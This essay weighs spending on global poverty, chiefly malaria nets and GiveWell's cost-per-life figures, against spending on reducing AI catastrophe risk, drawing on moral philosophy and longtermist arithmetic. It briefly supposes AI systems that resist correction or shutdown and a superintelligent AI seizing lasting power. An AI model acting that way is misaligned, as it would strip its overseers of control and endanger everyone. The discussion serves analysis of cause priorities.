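# Reducing poverty now or reducing the risk of AI catastrophe: how the two are weighed

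## What is being compared, and in what units

Cause prioritisation means comparing social problems to find out where money or work does the most good. Donors and career advisers disagree about whether it does more good to address global poverty or the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, two of the problems they compare most often.

A donor with $1 billion could buy insecticide-treated bed nets for families in places where malaria is common, or pay researchers, engineers and policy staff who try to make advanced AI safer. Coefficient Giving, the American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has allocated that much for 2026 to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, after recently raising the figure from $175 million.

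A charity can count the bed nets it hands out, and researchers can run trials to check whether fewer children die where people sleep under them. A funder of AI safety is trying to lower the probability of a catastrophe, and has to estimate how much its money changes that probability, because nobody can count the catastrophes that did not happen.

### The two aims

Human development means improvement in people's health, income, schooling and freedom, and here chiefly those of the world's poorest. The United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) *Human Development Report 1990* called it "a process of enlarging people's choices". The economist Mahbub ul Haq developed the approach from Amartya Sen's work on capabilities, meaning what people are able to be and do. UNDP's *What is Human Development?* (2015) therefore describes income as a means, not the goal. UNDP tracks progress with an index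 that combines health, education and income on a scale from 0 to 1. The index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, against about 0.005 a year before 2020, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*. That is the slowest progress since the index began, excluding the pandemic years. Bed nets serve one part of human development, the survival of young children. African children under five account for about 70% of the roughly 600,000 malaria deaths each year, based on figures in GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*.

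An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI, through loss of control or misuse, kills a large share of humanity or permanently disempowers it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The two only partly overlap. An attack with an AI-designed virus that killed a billion people would be an AI catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people.

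How much worse extinction is than a lesser disaster depends on whether future people count. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the death tolls are 7.92 billion and 8 billion, so the second war is only about 1% worse if we count only people alive today. It is far worse if we also count future generations, because they would never exist. The example depends on recovery, since a war whose survivors could never rebuild civilisation would also be an existential catastrophe.

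Loss of control and misuse call for different work. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue unintended aims and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. In misuse, the systems obey someone who wants to build a weapon or seize power. 80,000 Hours ranks the loss of control of autonomous systems and the use of AI to concentrate power among the world's most pressing problems, and estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. Research that makes systems more obedient helps prevent a loss of control, but it does nothing by itself to stop a dictator who owns obedient systems. The donor's second option therefore covers several kinds of work, and their costs may differ widely.

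### The units

Cost per life saved is spending divided by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100. GiveWell thinks half of those nets would have reached people anyway, so the estimate depends only on what the grant adds.

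Lives are a crude unit because a treatment may add sixty years or six months, so health economists count years. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year in full health. A year at half of full health counts as 0.5, so a treatment that raises someone from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years yields 2 QALYs. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) measure lost health by adding the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, with the years of illness weighted by severity. An older calculation in *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets* put the cost of nets at $3,340 per life saved and about $100 per DALY averted, so one death counted as about 33 lost years of healthy life.

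The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, so together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and the agency stresses that it does not estimate what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen.

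That is more than 3,000 times GiveWell's cost per life saved in Congo, but the American figure measures how much people in a rich country will pay for safety, not how much it costs to provide it. Willingness to pay rises with income, so using it to compare lives across countries places a lower value on the lives of poor people, which few people on any side of this debate would accept.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In a world of 8 billion people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million has an expected value of 8,000 present lives, although it will almost certainly save no one.

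The marginal dollar is the next dollar spent on a cause, and it may do far less good than the average dollar spent so far. If the first $100 million spent on a disease saves 25,000 lives and the next $100 million saves 10,000, the average cost over both rounds is about $5,700 per life, but a donor who funds the second round pays $10,000 per life. Spending on malaria nets follows this pattern to some degree, because funders can serve the places with the most malaria first. GiveWell says it generally expects the cost of saving a life to rise over time.

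Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. If nets stayed at $4,100 per life, a donor who spends $1 billion on AI safety would give up the chance to avert about 240,000 deaths. If only people alive today count, the AI work would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 30 in a million, or 0.003 percentage points, to save as many lives in expectation. The required reduction is smaller if later generations count, and larger if the donor counts years of life instead of lives, since a small child has more years ahead than the average person.

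Few donors make such a calculation. The search found explicit cost-effectiveness thresholds only at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. For countries, Drake (2023), in *Why cost effectiveness thresholds for global health*, reports an emerging consensus that the threshold for health spending should equal its opportunity cost elsewhere in health care.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

For most problems nobody has a cost per life. Grant-makers and career advisers then fall back on three rougher quantities: how large a problem is, how much others already do about it, and how readily it yields to effort. Open Philanthropy created the framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives it a numerical form:

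(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The ratios stand for scale, tractability (80,000 Hours calls it solvability) and neglectedness. The middle terms cancel, which leaves the quantity a donor wants.

Suppose the world loses 10 million healthy years to a disease annually and spends $100 million on it, and doubling that spending would remove 1% of the harm. Scale is then 100,000 healthy years for each percentage point of the problem solved. Tractability is 0.01 percentage points for each 1% increase in spending, and neglectedness is a 1% increase for each extra $1 million. Multiplying the three gives 1,000 healthy years per $1 million, or $1,000 per healthy year. If the world already spent $1 billion and doubling that still removed 1% of the harm, an extra $1 million would save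 only 100 healthy years.

Because real problems differ by factors of thousands, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a tenfold difference, and adds the scores. The invented disease gets 10 for scale, 4 for tractability and 6 for neglectedness. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking when two totals differ by 4 or more, and regards a difference of 3 or less as a close call. It does not believe that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, as its scores imply, partly because an extreme score may be a mistake.

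The usual defence of this sort of arithmetic is that intuition does worse. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites an experiment in which people offered about the same amount to save 2,000 birds from oil as to save 200,000. Funding can also be out of proportion to the size of a problem. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and attracts about 100 times as much research money. That works out at about twelve times as much per death.

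The next dollar for tuberculosis research does not necessarily do twelve times as much good, because the return on the next dollar can differ from the average return. This is where the framework most often misleads. Childhood vaccination has an excellent record, but governments and large foundations already pay for most of it, so a new donor may find little left to buy at the old price. The formula has the same problem, because its tractability term is an average over a doubling of resources. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling produces the same gain. If so, the extra dollars for the invented disease buy healthy years at an average of $1,000 each, but the price rises from about $690 for the first dollar to about $1,390 for the last.

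Other problems do not follow a smooth curve. A method for controlling very capable AI, like a vaccine, might be worth little until it is complete. The money that pays for the hard final step is then worth as much as the money that paid for the easy beginning, so neglect is weak evidence that extra money would do more good. Scores also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. "Malaria" scores better than "global health" because it is a promising part of the larger problem, so a comparison of a narrow cause with a broad one partly reflects how the two were defined.

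The largest difficulty in comparing poverty and AI risk is choosing a common yardstick. 80,000 Hours puts a 0.01% reduction in extinction risk on the same row of its scale as saving 10 million healthy years annually. It calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and says its choice of yardsticks is not fully up to date with its own thinking. Moving the extinction column by two rows changes the result a hundredfold, even with no new evidence about malaria or AI. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to put much more weight on scale and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to judge over the medium term. That shift favours very large problems with uncertain remedies, such as AI risk.

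### How the dispute began

The two causes had separate origins. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities achieve the most per dollar. The argument about extinction came from philosophy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper.

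Both lines of thought met in effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010. Its members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many give or choose careers accordingly. 80,000 Hours grew out of this movement. By its own account, it started with global poverty in 2009, turned to factory farming and then future generations, and in 2016 published an article calling AI probably the most transformative technology of our lifetimes.

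By 2015 the movement's members disagreed openly about priorities. At its conference that August, the programmer Jeff Kaufman gave a talk defending poverty work. The published text, *Why Global Poverty?* (Kaufman 2015), compares the $9.1 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency would spend to prevent a death with GiveWell's estimate at the time of about $2,300 to save a life with mosquito nets. It also cites a British threshold of about $50,000 for a year of healthy life. Kaufman noticed that the two official figures together imply a lifespan of 180 years, but he did not know why. One likely reason is that the American figure measures what people would pay for safety, while the British one is a cut-off for a fixed health budget.

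Kaufman granted that AI risk was neglected but objected that work on it lacked feedback. Someone who hands out nets can find out whether they work and adjust, but a researcher who proves theorems about hypothetical AI systems may win the respect of mathematicians while working on the wrong theorems, and "everything will still seem like it's going well." Work on well-understood dangers such as asteroids did offer feedback, but he thought governments were already handling those.

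The objection is serious, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Kaufman drew from it. A lack of feedback makes it easy to waste money, but it doesn't make the problem smaller, and a donor can also pay people to find out what would count as progress. Kaufman came to this view himself. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (June 2022), he called his earlier treatment of existential risk "mostly wrong". He had missed that research into the poorly understood risks was a strong candidate for funding, and that it would probably turn up direct work more valuable than the best options in global poverty. His complaint about theorems had been aimed at one institute, and about a year after the talk, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* moved the field towards experiments. He had also lost confidence in governments, partly from watching them respond to the pandemic.

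He still did not tell donors to switch because, as far as he could tell in 2022, the solid projects for the long-term future were limited more by a lack of people and time to grow than by a lack of money. With the same values, he gave different advice about careers. He thought existential risk was probably the better choice for someone about to change careers, depending on personal fit.

The disagreement now has four main positions. People who put poverty first hold that severe suffering today, which tested remedies can relieve, has a stronger claim on money than uncertain gains against a future danger. Those who put future generations first hold that so many people may live in the future that even a small reduction in existential risk outweighs almost anything else money can buy. Others prioritize AI risk for the sake of people alive now, because they think the chance of catastrophe within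 those people's lifetimes is high enough to justify this without counting later generations. Some funders, including Coefficient Giving, divide their budgets because they doubt that they should base all their spending on a single set of moral and factual assumptions.

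## The case for putting present poverty and disease first

People who put poverty first make arguments about rescue, the worst off, what we owe to living people, and evidence. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

### The present need

Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, up from 578,000 in 2015, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) *World malaria report 2025 partner briefing*. The death rate fell slightly, from 14.9 to 13.8 per 100,000 people at risk, because the population at risk grew faster than the number of deaths. WHO had aimed to cut this rate by at least 75% by 2025. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, expected the figures for 2025 to be worse (*Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*, 2025).

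Malaria causes only some of the deaths among young children. More than four million children under five die each year in low- and middle-income countries, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). If children there died at the same rate as children in rich countries, about seven in eight of those deaths would not happen.

Meanwhile, official aid from rich countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, according to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that tracks aid. This was the largest annual fall on record and returned aid to its 2015 level. Coefficient Giving (2026) cites a projection that health aid will be more than 25% below its 2024 level by 2030.

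Several groups have tried to estimate how many people will die because of aid cuts. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), an analysis in *The Lancet Global Health*, projects 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 if current trends continue (95% uncertainty interval 6.2 to 12.6 million) and 22.6 million if the cuts are much deeper (16.3 to 29.3 million). The researchers compared aid and death rates in 93 countries over two decades and found that higher aid went with 23% lower mortality, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. They then projected death rates under smaller aid budgets.

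An earlier paper in *The Lancet* took the same two steps for the US Agency for International Development (USAID) alone. It used data from 133 countries and projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, according to the UCLA Fielding School of Public Health. Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* gives two lower figures. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, estimated 1.6 million deaths a year from American cuts to health and humanitarian aid. Brooke Nichols of Boston University found that cuts to USAID's health programmes had already killed over 787,000 people.

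The uncertainty intervals don't account for the possibility that the method is wrong. Countries that received more aid may have improved partly for other reasons, and governments may replace some of the lost money. But a sudden cut may do more harm than a slow increase did good. The totals could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but even Nichols's count is higher than a year's deaths from malaria.

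The cuts also increase the effect of a private gift, because official funders are less likely to provide the money otherwise. GiveWell used to deduct 15% from its estimate for a mosquito-net campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to allow for money that others might have supplied. After the Global Fund reduced Congo's malaria budget by 12%, GiveWell lowered the deduction to about 5%.

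### The duty to rescue

The philosopher Peter Singer published "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in 1972, when millions of refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, had recently lacked food and shelter. His argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
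3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving to relief agencies, at no comparable sacrifice.

It follows that giving is a duty for them rather than optional generosity. Few people reject the first premise. Singer supports the second with the example of someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes. Singer adds that neither the child's distance nor the presence of other people who could help makes a moral difference.

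Most critics object that the second premise demands too much. There is always another child to save, so a person would have to keep giving until the next gift caused him about as much suffering as it prevented. Singer also offers a weaker version, which does not require us to sacrifice anything morally significant, and he thinks even this would change how people in rich countries live. The dispute matters a great deal to someone deciding how much to give, but much less to a donor who has already set aside $1 billion and is deciding where to spend it.

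The argument's second premise covers anything bad, which is a different problem for such a donor. An AI catastrophe would be very bad, so the duty to prevent bad things extends to it. Singer has accepted something close to this. In 2013 he, Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage argued in "Preventing Human Extinction" that people should do more to reduce the risk of extinction.

A defender of poverty work can reply that the pond example persuades us because the passer-by can see the child and knows how to save her, while nobody has that sort of knowledge about AI. This difference is real, but it is one of probability. Someone who hears that a child may have fallen into the pond still ought to go and look, unless another child is drowning in front of him. Singer's premises give rich people a strong reason to give, but they do not settle which cause should come first without facts about what each gift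 is likely to achieve.

### Priority to the worst off

Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. An extra dollar then adds welfare roughly in inverse proportion to income, which makes it worth about 100 times as much to someone who lives on $700 a year as to someone who lives on $70,000.

GiveWell uses this curve and assigns a value of 1.44 to each one-unit increase in ln(consumption) for one person for one year, so doubling a person's consumption for a year is worth 1 (1.44 × ln 2 ≈ 1). On that scale, an extra $100 is worth 0.19 to the poorer person and 0.002 to the richer one. The ratio is about 94 instead of 100 because each further dollar is worth slightly less to the poorer person than the one before.

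The ratio depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If a dollar adds 1/*c*^η to welfare, the ratio is 100^η, which is 10 when η is 0.5 and 1,000 when η is 1.5. Prioritarians would raise the ratio further, because they hold that the same gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is.

This is a good reason to help poor people abroad before people with ordinary incomes in rich countries. It is less relevant to AI safety, because safety researchers' salaries are a cost of work that is meant to benefit everyone a catastrophe would kill, including all the world's poor. The logarithmic curve describes the value of gains in income, and it gives no reason to think a rich person's death matters only a hundredth as much as a poor person's.

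Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, which gives some support to malaria prevention when we compare whole lives. A child who dies of malaria at two has had far less than an adult who dies in a catastrophe at forty, and so has a better claim to be among the worst off. A prioritarian could therefore accept a higher cost per life saved for bed nets than for AI safety. How much higher depends on how much extra weight she gives to the worst off, and a moderate weight could not justify choosing nets if AI safety prevented a thousand times as many deaths for the same money.

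### The claims of living people

In the arguments above, a donor may add up benefits across people. Many philosophers reject this. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should interrupt it however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the technician's.

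Full anti-aggregationists compare people's claims one at a time and satisfy the strongest. Partial aggregationists allow numbers to count, but only among claims of similar strength. They would say that saving many people's legs can outweigh saving one person's life, but that preventing headaches cannot, however many there are.

*Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), by Emma Curran, applies these views to work against catastrophes. Curran considers two ways of measuring a claim when the outcome is uncertain. An *ex ante* claim is the harm a person faces multiplied by the change in that person's chance of suffering it. Work against a catastrophe usually changes each person's chance very little, so each claim is weak. An *ex post* claim depends on what happens to people, whoever they turn out to be. Curran argues that these claims are also weak, because the work will probably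 make no difference to whether the catastrophe occurs.

GiveWell expects the net campaign in Ituri to put about 300,000 more children under nets and to prevent about 2,500 deaths among them, so each child's risk of dying falls by about 1 in 120. Suppose that $1 billion of AI safety work lowered the chance of extinction by 30 in a million, roughly enough to match nets on expected lives saved. Each living person's risk would fall by about 1 in 33,000. A donor who adds up the benefits would be indifferent between the two, but one who compares *ex ante* claims one by one would find the child's claim about 280 times as strong and would buy nets.

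If humanity becomes extinct, the people who would have lived later will never exist, so on a person-affecting view nobody has wronged them. Karri Heikkinen argues in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (2022) that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of non-aggregative and partially aggregative views. He advises its supporters to argue against those views instead of trying to accommodate them.

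There is a good case against comparing people's claims one by one instead of adding them up. Suppose a government could either remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of a billion people or save one person from certainly losing a leg. The first policy would prevent about 1,000 deaths. But if we compare *ex ante* claims, which depend on the risk each person faces beforehand, the government should save the leg, because each of the billion has a far weaker claim than the person who would lose it. Few people would want a health ministry to work that way. Defenders can switch to *ex post* claims, which depend on what actually happens to people, so that each of the 1,000 deaths counts in full. But an AI catastrophe would then also produce billions of full-strength claims, even if we discount them for being unlikely.

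Nets do not fit the claims argument perfectly either, because no one can identify in advance which children a net will save. The large Congo grant that GiveWell approved in May 2026 pays for campaigns until 2029, and some of the children who will sleep under those nets had not been conceived at the time. Defenders can include these children because they will exist anyway, but they must then include everyone else who will exist anyway and whom an AI catastrophe might kill in the next few decades. The argument is strongest against the view that future generations come first. It is much weaker against the worry that AI will kill people who are alive today, because those people have the same complaint against dying as the children in Ituri.

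### Evidence, and how GiveWell estimates the cost of a life

Malaria net programmes provide the kind of feedback that Kaufman found lacking in AI safety work. GiveWell's July 2026 estimate of the cost per life saved in Ituri shows how much such a figure depends on measurement and how much on judgement.

In *ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), its page on the large Congo grant, GiveWell estimates that each additional insecticide-treated net costs about $6, including delivery. Reaching one child under five costs more, about $24 in Ituri, because nets also go to older people and not everyone uses them. At that cost, a $9.6 million grant reaches 400,000 young children. About 24% of them would have slept under a net anyway, so roughly 300,000 do so because of the grant.

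Next comes the effect on deaths. GiveWell relies mainly on a review by Pryce and colleagues (2018) of 23 randomised trials. It estimates that a year of effective protection reduces a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place, and uses 50% for Ituri. Without nets, about 1.1% of young children there would die of malaria each year. The nets protect them for about 1.5 years. The number of deaths prevented is then

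300,000 × 1.5 × 1.1% × 50% ≈ 2,500,

or one for about every $3,800.

To compare this with other programmes, GiveWell assigns moral weights to different outcomes. It counts doubling one person's consumption for a year as 1, preventing the death of a newborn as 84 and preventing the death of a five-year-old as 134. It counts preventing the death of a child under five from malaria as 116. Its benchmark is the good done by using cash to raise the consumption of someone who lives on $2.15 a day, which GiveWell puts at about 0.003 units per dollar. By preventing deaths among young children, the Ituri campaign does about 9 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark.

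Preventing those deaths accounts for 63% of the benefits GiveWell models. The rest come from preventing deaths among older people (17%) and from higher incomes later in life for children who avoid malaria (21%). Including these benefits raises the multiple to about 14. GiveWell then adds 53% for other benefits and drawbacks of the programme, subtracts 25% for factors specific to the grantee, and subtracts about another 5% for effects on other funders. The result is 16 times the benchmark, or $3,700 per life saved.

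GiveWell also gives a range for each step. The last column of the table below shows how the final multiple changes when one input moves from its 25th to its 75th percentile.

| Input | Best guess | 25th to 75th percentile | Final multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | $18 to $30 | 21 to 13 |
| Children who would have had a net anyway | 24% | 15% to 32% | 18 to 14 |
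| Years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 11 to 21 |
| Yearly malaria death rate under five | 1.1% | 0.44% to 1.8% | 6 to 25 |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 50% | 40% to 60% | 13 to 19 |
| Grantee-level factors | −25% | −50% to 0% | 11 to 21 |
| Money others would have supplied | −4% | −6% to −1% | 15 to 16 |

The largest source of uncertainty is how many children die of malaria, because many deaths in Congo go without a medical diagnosis. The trials contribute little of the uncertainty. GiveWell estimates that malaria contributes to 56% of deaths among children under five nationwide, and thinks this could be off by 30% either way. Researchers who took tissue samples from 294 dead children in Sierra Leone found malaria among the causes in 43% of cases.

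The cost per life saved also varies by place and year. GiveWell's *Support for ITN Campaigns in Chad, DRC, Nigeria, and Zambia (December 2024)* put it at about $4,300 in Nigeria, while GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average of $5,500 for the nets it funded between 2022 and 2024. GiveWell's best estimate is that the $276 million grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with a range of 5.4 to 20.8. The low end is below GiveWell's current minimum of 6 times the benchmark, which it reduced from 8 in 2026 because it expected to have more money. If the cost per life saved rises in proportion as the multiple falls, a grant that just meets the minimum saves a life for about $10,000. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledges that the new gifts will further lower the value of the next dollar.

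A trial cannot determine moral weights. GiveWell based its weights on staff opinion, a survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, and a survey of about 70 large donors. GiveWell (2025) calls the result unsatisfactory. In early 2019, GiveWell valued preventing a child's death at 48. With that weight, the 9 in the Ituri calculation would be less than 4, though the nets would save the same number of children.

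GiveWell can use evidence to check its estimates and correct them. It compared households on either side of provincial borders in Congo where only one side had recently received nets, and found that the campaigns had reduced malaria infections and child deaths by about as much as it had predicted. Other checks led it to revise its estimates. Trials of vitamin A supplements found 19% fewer deaths among young children, but GiveWell now expects a reduction of only 1% to 11% in the places it models. It also concluded that one well-known cash programme does three to four times as much good as it had thought. For Ituri, it published forecasts that it can later check, including a 40% chance of finding that net use there is more than 10% below the national average.

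Evidence matters even to someone who cares only about expected value. In a 2011 essay, "Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally", Holden Karnofsky argued that we should combine any estimate with what we already believe about similar projects, and give it less weight the more error it may contain. Suppose we measure projects on a logarithmic scale and expect most of them to fall within a factor of three or so of a benchmark. An estimate of 16 times the benchmark should then shrink to about 8 if such estimates are typically off by a factor of two. An estimate of 1,000 times the benchmark should shrink to about 1.5 if such estimates are typically off by a factor of 100, so the project with the much larger estimate is the worse bet.

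The result depends heavily on the starting belief. If a few projects are vastly better than the rest, large estimates should shrink less. The starting belief is also based on ordinary charities, which may have little in common with work to prevent extinction. The measurements for nets are incomplete too. They cover only whether children survive, and nobody has measured how the survival of 67,000 more people affects Congo, or anyone else, over the following century.

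### Growth and institutions

Some of the sharpest critics of health programmes with measurable results also want to end poverty. By the World Bank's count, close to 800 million people in China left extreme poverty in the four decades after 1978, mainly because the economy grew. Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead argued in "Growth and the Case against Randomista Development" (2020) that research and advocacy for economic growth probably do more good than the programmes that randomised trials can test. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), trace poverty to institutions that let a small group take most of the wealth. Angus Deaton warned in *The Great Escape* (2013) that large amounts of aid can make such institutions worse, because a government funded from abroad depends less on its citizens' consent.

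Growth is attractive under GiveWell's own weights. Suppose a reform adds one percentage point to annual growth for 20 years in a country of 100 million people who live on $700 a year. Incomes end up about 22% higher than they would have been, which is worth 0.29 units per person per year, or 29 million units a year for the country. If the gain lasts another 20 years, it adds up to about 570 million units. Spending $100 million on nets at 16 times the benchmark yields about 5 million units. Spending the same amount on promoting the reform would do better if it had even a 1% chance of bringing the reform about.

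Supporters of health programmes answer that nobody knows how to achieve that 1%. Economists disagree about which reforms raise growth, and governments decide whether to adopt them. A donor could spend for decades on advice that ministers ignore, while children die for lack of a net. The two aims also overlap somewhat, since about a fifth of the benefit that GiveWell expects in Ituri is higher income in adulthood.

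The growth argument is a problem for donors who prefer poverty work to AI safety because the results of poverty work can be measured. A donor who funds work with a 1% chance of achieving a large reform no longer requires measured results, so she needs another reason to reject a small chance of preventing a catastrophe. If she insists on measurement, she can keep funding bed nets, but she can't fund the kind of change that has reduced poverty most.

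## The case from the number of future people

A donor willing to pay for a 1% chance of a large reform has to ask how much good the reform would do. People who put future generations first think preventing human extinction would do more good than anything else, because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet.

### Parfit, Bostrom and Ord

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) held that the step from 99% of people dead to everyone dead is worse than the step from peace to 99% dead. He reasoned that the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so a war that killed everyone could prevent nearly all of civilisation's possible history. He expected most people to disagree with his view, and a later study found that they do, according to the Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre.

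He thought two kinds of people would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Others care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would regret losing the achievements that only later centuries could reach. The second group has a strong reason to prevent extinction, but no obvious way to weigh a lost century of science against a child's life. The calculations below all count lives rather than achievements.

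In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Nick Bostrom calculated how many future lives a small reduction in existential risk could be worth. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, then 10¹⁶ people could still live. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸). Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe.

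In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes turning reluctantly to risks to humanity's future after years of work on global poverty. He had promised to give at least a tenth of his income to the poorest people and had founded Giving What We Can for others who wanted to do the same. He came to think that these risks were as urgent as present suffering and more neglected, and that future people may be even less able to protect themselves than the poor are today. He also gives reasons for reducing the risks that do not depend on how many people will live later. According to EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk*, these reasons concern the present, the past, the virtues of a civilisation and humanity's cosmic significance.

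In one of his last talks, quoted in a profile on the EA Forum, Parfit called the suffering and early deaths of the world's poorest people "the greatest moral problem" that rich people are likely to face.

### The premises

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, give the most explicit version of the argument. By strong longtermism they mean the view that effects on the far future, which starts about a hundred years from now, are the most important feature of what we do today. Their argument has four main premises:

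1. A person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives.
2. The expected number of future people is vast.
3. Some things we can do now would predictably change how many of them live, or how well.
4. Nothing we can do for people in the next hundred years has as much expected value.

It follows that the best uses of money today are close to the best for the far future, and that most of their benefits will come in the far future. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat the argument.

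Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the number of future people: 10¹⁴, 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴. The lowest assumes that humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with 10 billion lives per century. Settling the Solar System could allow 10²⁷ lives, and there could be 10⁴⁵ if conscious computer programs spread across the Milky Way. Even if these larger futures are very unlikely, they account for most of the expected number. A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System is enough to produce the middle estimate. The highest is their main estimate, and they think the true expected number is higher still. A 50% chance of no future people at all would only halve the result.

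The third premise may seem doubtful, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to foresee. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the world can enter states it is very unlikely to leave. Extinction is one, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Another is a world controlled by a superintelligent AI, either because it seized power or because a dictator used it to crush his rivals and then made it his successor. Such an AI would not age and could copy itself, so it might rule for as long as civilisation lasted. If we can change the chance of entering one of these states, our influence does not fade. But the gain from avoiding extinction this century is much smaller if later centuries are just as dangerous.

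### Greaves and MacAskill's arithmetic

Greaves and MacAskill use malaria nets as their near-term example. They assume that nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and they don't count any effects the nets may have on the far future.

For AI, they cite a survey of 352 leading researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from human-level AI was 5%. They then assume a much lower figure, a 0.1% chance over the coming century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The calculation is

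0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for $1 billion

which is 10⁻¹² for each $100. Multiplying by 10¹⁴ future people gives 100 lives per $100. They make similar estimates for searching for the remaining large asteroids and for strengthening health systems against pandemics.

| Lives saved per $100, in expectation | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
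| Asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the number of future people, 10¹⁴, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bed nets, but asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness do less good than nets. The argument then depends entirely on AI safety, which has the weakest evidence of the three. Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids remain to be found and what finding them would cost, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety money achieves.

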